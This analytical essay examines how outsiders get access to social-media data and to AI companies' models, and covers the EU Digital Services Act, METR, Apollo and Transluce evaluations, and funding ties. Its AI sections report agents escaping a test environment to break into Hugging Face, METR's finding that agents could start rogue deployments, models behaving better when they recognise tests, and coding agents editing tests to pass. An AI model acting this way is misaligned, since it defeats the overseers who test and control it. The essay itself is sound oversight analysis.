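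A fake account's feed may differ from a real person's, so these percentages could be off for ordinary users. The missing information about each post is probably a bigger problem for overseers. TikTok's API supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the website sent to a browser. The information missing from the two research APIs included labels showing that a platform had moderated a post or shown it to fewer people. Researchers therefore learn much less from this data about what the company did than about what its users did.

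### The 2020 election study

Meta gave a group of outside academics much deeper access during the 2020 US election, which let them run experiments that are impossible through an API. In one, Meta replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months, and the researchers detected no effect on political polarization. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the project could happen only because the company agreed to it.

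Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't want the project to be the model for future collaborations. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". The phrase fits any study that needs a company's approval, even if the researchers have no partnership with the company. Even if Meta leaves every conclusion alone, it can still shape what the public learns by declining to support studies of more awkward questions. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, no comparable project has followed.

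### Lawsuits and safer questions

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform, and demanded tens of millions of dollars. A federal judge dismissed the case, writing that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others" (quoted in Samuel 2025, *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*). In November 2023, X sued the watchdog group Media Matters over a report that advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts.

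About half of the 167 researchers in the coalition's survey worried about legal action if they kept studying X. Some later accounts go further. According to Bruns's notes, more than half of Twitter researchers cancelled projects because they feared a lawsuit, and Samuel writes that most of those who dropped or changed studies cited that fear. But Josephine Lukito, one of the researchers behind the survey, told CJR only that about half were concerned. Researchers can fear a lawsuit and still continue their work, so the survey is better evidence of widespread fear than of how many projects that fear ended.

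A lawsuit can frighten people who need nothing from X, so this isn't purely an effect of dependence. But losing the API makes researchers more vulnerable to lawsuits, because those who turn to scraping (using software to collect data from web pages) may break the platform's terms of use. X's case against the center relied partly on an accusation of scraping.

Researchers may also choose safer questions to keep a company's permission. One successful applicant told the European Commission that they had designed their proposal to be "impossible for X to reject". X still asked them three times to confirm that they would study misinformation only in the context of elections. This single case doesn't show how common such caution is.

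### The legal right to data in Europe

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* says that before the EU adopted the act in 2022, independent researchers either worked in a legal gray zone or depended on close collaboration with platforms. Article 40 of the act gives them a right to data from online services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request platform data. Under Article 40(12), they ask the platform for public data, and the platform decides whether they qualify. Under Article 40(4), they apply through a regulator for internal data, such as the results of a company's experiments with its features.

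The second route works as follows:

1. A researcher at a research organization writes a separate application for each platform. It has to explain which systemic risk to the EU the project concerns, such as harm to elections or to children, and why the data isn't available elsewhere. Applicants also have to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of commercial interests and explain how they will keep the data secure.
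2. A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator reviews the application, often over several rounds. The coordinator in the researcher's own country can help, but the one in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most platforms, that country is Ireland.
3. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because sharing the data would reveal trade secrets.
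4. If the platform doesn't comply, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Researchers don't have to be based in the EU to apply. This route gives the company far less discretion, since it can no longer turn down a researcher whose work it dislikes. But regulators can also be slow. The Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, as it announced in *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2026).

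In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. Researchers should therefore be able to request data about ChatGPT under Article 40, though this does not necessarily allow them to test the models behind it.

The DSA doesn't cover Britain. An expert taskforce there concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

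### Enforcing Article 40 against X

X had to start giving researchers public data in August 2023. For the first ten weeks, the only route it advertised was its paid API. X later told the Commission that researchers could have applied by email, but it had never announced this, and none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew about it.

X introduced an application form in November 2023. Researchers submitted 143 applications by the end of the year, and X approved none of them before January 26, 2024. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside their other duties. The form asked about indirect sources of funding and an organization's board members. Two researchers told the Commission they worried that X was using the form to map who paid for research in their field.

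The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. That is much lower than the 9 out of 31 (29%) in the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, but the survey was small and its respondents were volunteers.

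Alvarado Rincón and colleagues also describe a court case that their own organizations brought. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, wanted to look for coordinated manipulation on X around Hungary's 2026 election, but X refused to give it data. On February 17, 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide access until the end of June, without limits on volume. The court held that researchers have a right to data and can enforce that right themselves, and that they can sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling.

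The same group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought the group had waited too long to sue. A research team that can't get a lawyer within a month or two of a refusal may not get the data in time to study the election, even if it has a right to that data.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that don't forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission clarified several points before accepting it.

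Bekavac and Palmieri note that the plan promises "appropriate volumes of data" without specifying an amount. X could approve every eligible researcher and still leave half of what users see out of the data, as Instagram's follower rule did. They suggest that auditors compare what the API returns with what appears in users' feeds. This would be a much better test than checking that X has an application form.

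US political pressure could still weaken enforcement. The US government has said it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A US House committee has also published documents naming European disinformation researchers. Researchers who win access to the data may now have to worry about being named too.

### Scraping and donated data

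Researchers can avoid asking for permission by scraping what a platform shows its users. Bekavac and Palmieri needed scraped data to discover how much the official APIs left out. A researcher who relied on Meta's API alone could not easily have noticed the missing Instagram posts.

Scraping can collect personal information without consent, and a platform can block the scraping software or sue the researchers. X's new terms would reduce the risk of a lawsuit for eligible researchers in Europe, but X could still block their software.

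Data donation avoids most of the legal trouble. Users download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers, who can then see what happened on those people's accounts. The main difficulty is recruiting enough users with the relevant experiences. Suppose 1% of a platform's users see most of its violent content. A study with 500 donors would include about five of them, or fewer if people with alarming viewing habits are less willing to share their records. Donated data therefore works better for studying common experiences than the rare, serious harms that overseers often most want to find.

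### Had researchers relied too much on Twitter?

Some researchers see a benefit in the loss of Twitter's API. According to the talk that Bruns summarizes, Twitter had attracted more research than its popularity among ordinary people perhaps warranted, and a more varied field was "not entirely unwelcome". Twitter was a good place to study politicians and journalists, who used it heavily, but not the general public. Further studies of Twitter hashtags were also probably less valuable than good early research on TikTok.

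After the closure, researchers in the coalition's survey mostly planned to move to Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, all of which offered some kind of API. They had studied Twitter because it was convenient, and they were again picking convenient platforms rather than choosing the ones that most needed study.

Because Twitter had shared more data than other large platforms, it had also been the easiest to criticize. Researchers could count its bots and measure its hate speech. When access is voluntary, a company worried about its reputation therefore has a reason to share less than its rivals, and only a rule that covers all of them removes the advantage of doing so.

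## Access to AI models for outside evaluators

No equivalent of Europe's Article 40 gives researchers a right to test an AI company's unreleased models or read its internal records. Outsiders get only the access a company sells or offers, which ranges from an ordinary customer account to a desk inside the company.

### Five levels of access

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company's coding agent cheats, for example by editing the tests meant to check its work.

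An evaluator using the public API can give the released model a few hundred tasks and count how often it cheats. But the evaluator sees only what other customers see, which often leaves out the raw chain of thought.

Free credits let evaluators run bigger tests. If an AI agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator has to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $1 a task, that costs $30,000 for a single model.

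Access before release lets the evaluator report a problem while the company can still fix it, but the evaluator may not have long. Some outside reviewers have had less than a week with a model, while others have had more than 20 working days.

With access to internal records, the evaluator could find out what the company knew, including whether its own monitors had noticed the cheating, and whether anybody responded. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared the unredacted original, so METR could judge the redactions as well as the argument.

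In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. They can follow a model through training and talk to the engineers. If the model cheats, they might work out when the cheating started and which change caused it.

The company can end access at every level, and it usually gets more say over publication as the access gets deeper.

| Access | How the company can end it | What the company can hold back from publication |
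| --- | --- | --- |
| Public API | Close the account, change the terms or retire the model | Usually nothing |
| Free credits | Stop renewing them | Usually nothing, unless the grant's terms say otherwise |
| Models before release | Not offer the next one | Non-public information, and sometimes the whole report |
| Internal records | Stop sharing them | Non-public information |
| Embedded work | End the agreement or not renew it | Confidential information, defined differently in each agreement |

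A student who spends $50 on the API can publish an embarrassing result the same afternoon, while a team embedded at the company may have to leave out the evidence for a much worse finding.

Tests through the API are also becoming less reliable, because models can sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in testing and behave differently once customers are using it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to look inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even Apollo, METR and the US government's testing center lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

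### What ordinary researchers can lose

Most researchers have access to a model only through the public API, so the company's terms of use determine what they can study. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Someone testing whether the safeguards work may need to send the same requests as someone who wants the harmful answers, and an automated filter can't easily tell the two apart.

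If the company closes the researcher's account, the study stops, along with any other project that used the account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted evidence that it reproduced scenes from well-known films. He opened a new account to continue, and Midjourney banned him again. Proposed legal safe harbors would protect good-faith researchers from such bans, but most researchers currently have to rely on the company's goodwill.

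A company can also unintentionally end a study by retiring the model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. After they complained, OpenAI kept it available for research.

Suppose a study in March finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 12% of conversations, and a second team finds 5% in September. The company may have improved the chatbot, or the first team may have made a mistake. If the March version is no longer available, nobody outside the company can find out which. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, which they can download and keep, but the results don't show what a closed model would have done.

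### How much access an audit needs

More access isn't equally useful for every question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran three simulated audits to see what helped. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They then varied three things:

- Access ranged from the model's final output, through its numerical scores, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between a question and an answer.
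- Data was the number of questions the auditor could put to the model.
- Computing was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Data and computing mattered more here than access. To see why data would help, suppose a loan model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If an auditor tests 50 applications from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. Testing 5,000 from each group reduces it to 1 point, and the auditor can do this without seeing inside the model.

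In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a question with the model's response to a different one. Access was decisive for catching this, and the earliest hidden layers helped most, presumably because they still carry a lot of detail about the question the model actually received.

The third audit looked for lies in the replies of four large language models. The only crucial increase in access was to the hidden layer nearest the model's output, while more data and computing helped modestly. For kinds of lies that the probe hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but more computing did.

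These results suggest that auditors and companies could bargain. A company that refuses to share a model's internals could offer more free queries instead. That would be a reasonable trade in a fairness audit, but a poor one if the auditor suspects the company of swapping answers.

I wouldn't extend this too far, because the models in the first two audits were small classifiers that the researchers built themselves, and "computing" meant the size of a probe, not the computing power needed to run an AI agent for hours. The researchers also knew the right answers and could train their probes on them. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent would try to escape doesn't have those answers. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden goal, while a team limited to the API failed.

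Outside evaluators can get far less access than their questions require. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. METR carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

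### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a more ambitious arrangement that spring, with four competing companies at once. The *Frontier Risk Report* asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It took several steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was progressing. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.
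2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous. Until it approved any of this information, it could leave the exercise silently.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies had no right to approve the text.

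METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. Nobody could have reached that conclusion through a public API, because it depended on unreleased models and on how the companies monitored them.

The process protected the companies well, because each could read METR's private findings about it before deciding whether to stay, and readers would never know it had taken part if it left. All four companies in the report stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out. This could create a selection effect even if METR wrote candidly.

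METR attributes the silent exit to its need for strong working relationships with the companies. It also tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Those comparisons would help a regulator decide which company to look at first, and the company with the weakest monitoring presumably benefited most from their absence.

METR noted redactions in the text only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice. Even so, the process gave METR more freedom than its earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for review and approval. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

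### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

After the Hugging Face incident, several AI companies promised outsiders much closer access. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to do so immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-level" access on September 12.

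Neither company had worked out what this meant. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published a few days later, acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic gave more detail in October, when it announced its agreement with METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

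Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can tell the public about the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. This is hard to reconcile with embedding them, because a team that relies on the company's laptops, offices and unreleased models can't do the same work anywhere else. Anthropic may only want to avoid a narrower kind of dependence, such as an evaluator having to close if it lost the contract.

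### What METR could publish from inside Anthropic

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

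That comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR couldn't show readers most of its reasons because, according to the opening note, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

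According to the same note, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had started work in August, so an older agreement may have governed this report. If so, the October terms haven't had a proper test yet. Future reports should show whether the narrower categories make much difference. They may not, because "details of how it designs its models" could cover a lot of the evidence about research speed.

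The British parliament had the same problem when the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. In a reply on December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

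Competitors would probably learn something from details of how Anthropic trains its models, and faster competitors could make AI riskier. But this reasoning can justify hiding almost any evidence that research is accelerating, and governments would need that evidence if they wanted to slow that research down.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and gave each a different job:

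- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings.
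- METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's existing tests may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions.) METR has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

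The assessors can see some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and partly trained models. Mowshowitz praises the choice of organizations but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both describe the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, which is taking part, agrees that its access isn't "employee-level".

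Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides the equipment and workspace.

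Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its users twice as often as the released version, it could tell OpenAI and give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could publish only its results about the released model. This is a serious restriction because an internal model can do damage long before its release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

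Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can appeal to executives and to the same committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI's governance, so nobody with an outside regulator's powers would settle the dispute.

Working inside a company may also expose an evaluator's own secrets. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions private. If a company sees them in advance, it can train its model to pass. Transluce will be able to use some of its own tests, but on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, where the tests may be harder to protect.

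### Apollo's rules on redaction and staff statements

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits on Apollo's work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This right lets Apollo say when evidence is missing and how much that matters, but it doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal just because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Confidential information is often also unflattering, so OpenAI and Apollo could still disagree about the real reason for a request.

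The rule on what employees tell Apollo is stricter. For example, if an engineer mentions that one of OpenAI's monitoring systems was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's logs. Otherwise, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

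The rule is reasonable because an engineer may be wrong or may be repeating gossip. But it leaves Apollo with less freedom than a newspaper reporter has, who could confirm the story with a second employee and publish it without asking OpenAI to attest to anything.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Such rules are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators. In October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over sensitive information.

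OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had shared.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI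 fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids sharing. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, and Korbak says he doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

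The researchers also say that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake and is safest telling METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing any secrets by telling staff in writing what they may share with embedded evaluators.

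### Can METR be a real check on Anthropic?

Even if employees talk freely, the evaluator may have reasons to go easy on the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do the job Amodei proposed for it. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, but most of the objections would apply to those terms too.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Accountants can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR might not have many people left if it applied the same standard. Gyges also objects to METR receiving free tokens and to its funders' links with Anthropic.

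METR is also small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges argues that a team of this size couldn't even record everything Anthropic does.

Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR's staff know this. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. He also suspects that the arrangement is an attempt to evade real oversight, but offers no direct evidence of that intent.

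I find the objection about revocable access the most convincing. METR's small size matters less if it concentrates on one question at a time, as it did with Anthropic's research speed, but then its presence isn't evidence that the rest of the company is behaving well. The social ties are a fair concern, although they don't show that METR has softened anything.

The best evidence that evaluators can criticize an AI company without losing access comes from one case involving METR. In May 2026, METR published a review saying that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The review criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the way it presented the questions. Three months later, METR's staff began work inside Anthropic.

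In its next review, METR compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

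Anthropic uses numerical thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention, so even the difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

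These examples weaken the claim that METR can't check Anthropic at all. They don't show how METR would behave if it found something that threatened the company's business, such as a reason to stop training its next model. Anthropic could more easily tolerate criticism of a survey, or a disagreement over a threshold in a report that otherwise called the risk low.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case for embedding. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company monitors its agents and what it does when they misbehave, which a test of the finished model wouldn't show. If Apollo is right,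 evaluators who stay outside to protect their independence will miss some of the most dangerous problems.

People who support embedded evaluation disagree about how much the public should have to take on trust. Apollo Research has argued that an independent evaluator can examine a company's sensitive records and publish only its conclusion, which makes the company's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She doubts that anybody can simply "verify" AI companies' safety claims yet, because the claims are too vague and the science is too young, so she thinks other scientists need to see the evidence and form their own views. She also argues that publishing it would make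 it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

The disagreement affects how much weight to give Gyges's objections. If METR publishes its data and methods, a skeptical scientist can check the conclusions regardless of METR's personal ties, but if it publishes only a judgment, readers have to trust its independence and competence. METR's November report on Anthropic was closer to a judgment alone, though Cotra had called for publishing data and methods six weeks earlier. The British committee couldn't get the missing evidence either, so it has to rely on METR's word that the evidence supports the findings.

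## Who pays AI watchdogs and academic researchers

The British committee has to rely on METR's account of evidence the committee can't see, so it matters who funds METR. METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates, but industry money can still reach overseers through a company's employees and founders, and through foundations with ties to the company.

### Four routes for industry money

- A company can pay an overseer for a particular piece of work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, developed the math benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI. The company can end such payments by not ordering any more work.
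- A company can give grants. Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labor market, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports. Its executives can decide not to fund another round.
- Employees and founders can donate their own money. Each donor decides separately when to stop, but a fall in the company's share price would leave all of them with less to give.
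- A foundation can have donors or leaders with ties to a company. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient's staff choose most grants, and the couple can reduce the budget. Anthropic has no formal say in either decision.

A company that dislikes a report can cancel a contract the next day, so direct payment can easily deter criticism. Thousands of employees who donate would struggle to coordinate such a punishment. But if most of them share a view of what useful criticism looks like, they'll tend to fund groups that provide it, which is a selection effect.

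### What METR and Epoch AI accept

In a past fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it usually applied tighter limits in practice and had turned down some donations.

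The current rule is simpler. *Why donate?* says METR can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts where donors deposit money or shares, take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants to charities later. Without those words, an Anthropic engineer could have funded METR through an account at another institution.

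The wording doesn't clearly cover pooled funds, whose managers choose the recipients. METR receives money from several such funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, so an engineer who gives to one could presumably still support METR without intending to. This tie is much weaker, because the engineer couldn't threaten to stop funding METR in particular.

METR's other supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

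METR still uses free tokens from AI companies, though donors could pay for the tokens it uses for everyday engineering. In July 2026, for example, the donor Coefficient gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its computing budget.

Epoch AI takes payment from AI companies. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. When Epoch chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. The page doesn't list how much each company paid.

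Epoch gives amounts for most of its large donations. These add up to about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million, or 96%. Nearly half of Coefficient's total came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. These figures leave out small donations, contract income and one grant with no stated amount, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's whole income must be lower. But Epoch could probably lose any one of its AI company clients more easily than it could lose Coefficient.

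Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that these investments will give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. They give Epoch a financial interest in the industry's success, though a diversified portfolio keeps its interest in any one company small.

The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were among the organizations with no published rule on donations from AI company employees when Transformer checked in March. They may well turn down such money in practice, as METR did before it tightened its rule, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

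### How much depends on Coefficient Giving

Other organizations besides Epoch rely on Coefficient. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI also brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant.

Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its staff's recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient had directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

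Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. Such limits are meant to protect a group from one funder, but they make it more sensitive to losing the others. For example, if a group limits Good Ventures to half of its income, a $1 million gift from another donor lets it accept another $1 million from Good Ventures. If that donor later leaves, the group loses the $1 million gift and must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures to stay within its limit.

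A group with several donors may still depend on one organization's opinion of its work. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. If one adviser at Coefficient thought a group's work was poor, the group could lose most of its income even if it had five donors.

In 2022, AI safety groups lost a large donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from FTX's Future Fund lost promised money, and some had to return what they had received. This reduced the groups' capacity to work, but it had nothing to do with their findings.

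Coefficient's ties to Anthropic raise a different concern. Fortune (2025) reported that Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky has worked on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for managing severe risks). Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns significant equity in the company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

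Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, which helps prevent grantmakers from profiting from inside information. Nobody can tell from this rule whether a grantmaker who knows and likes people at Anthropic judges the company's critics fairly.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

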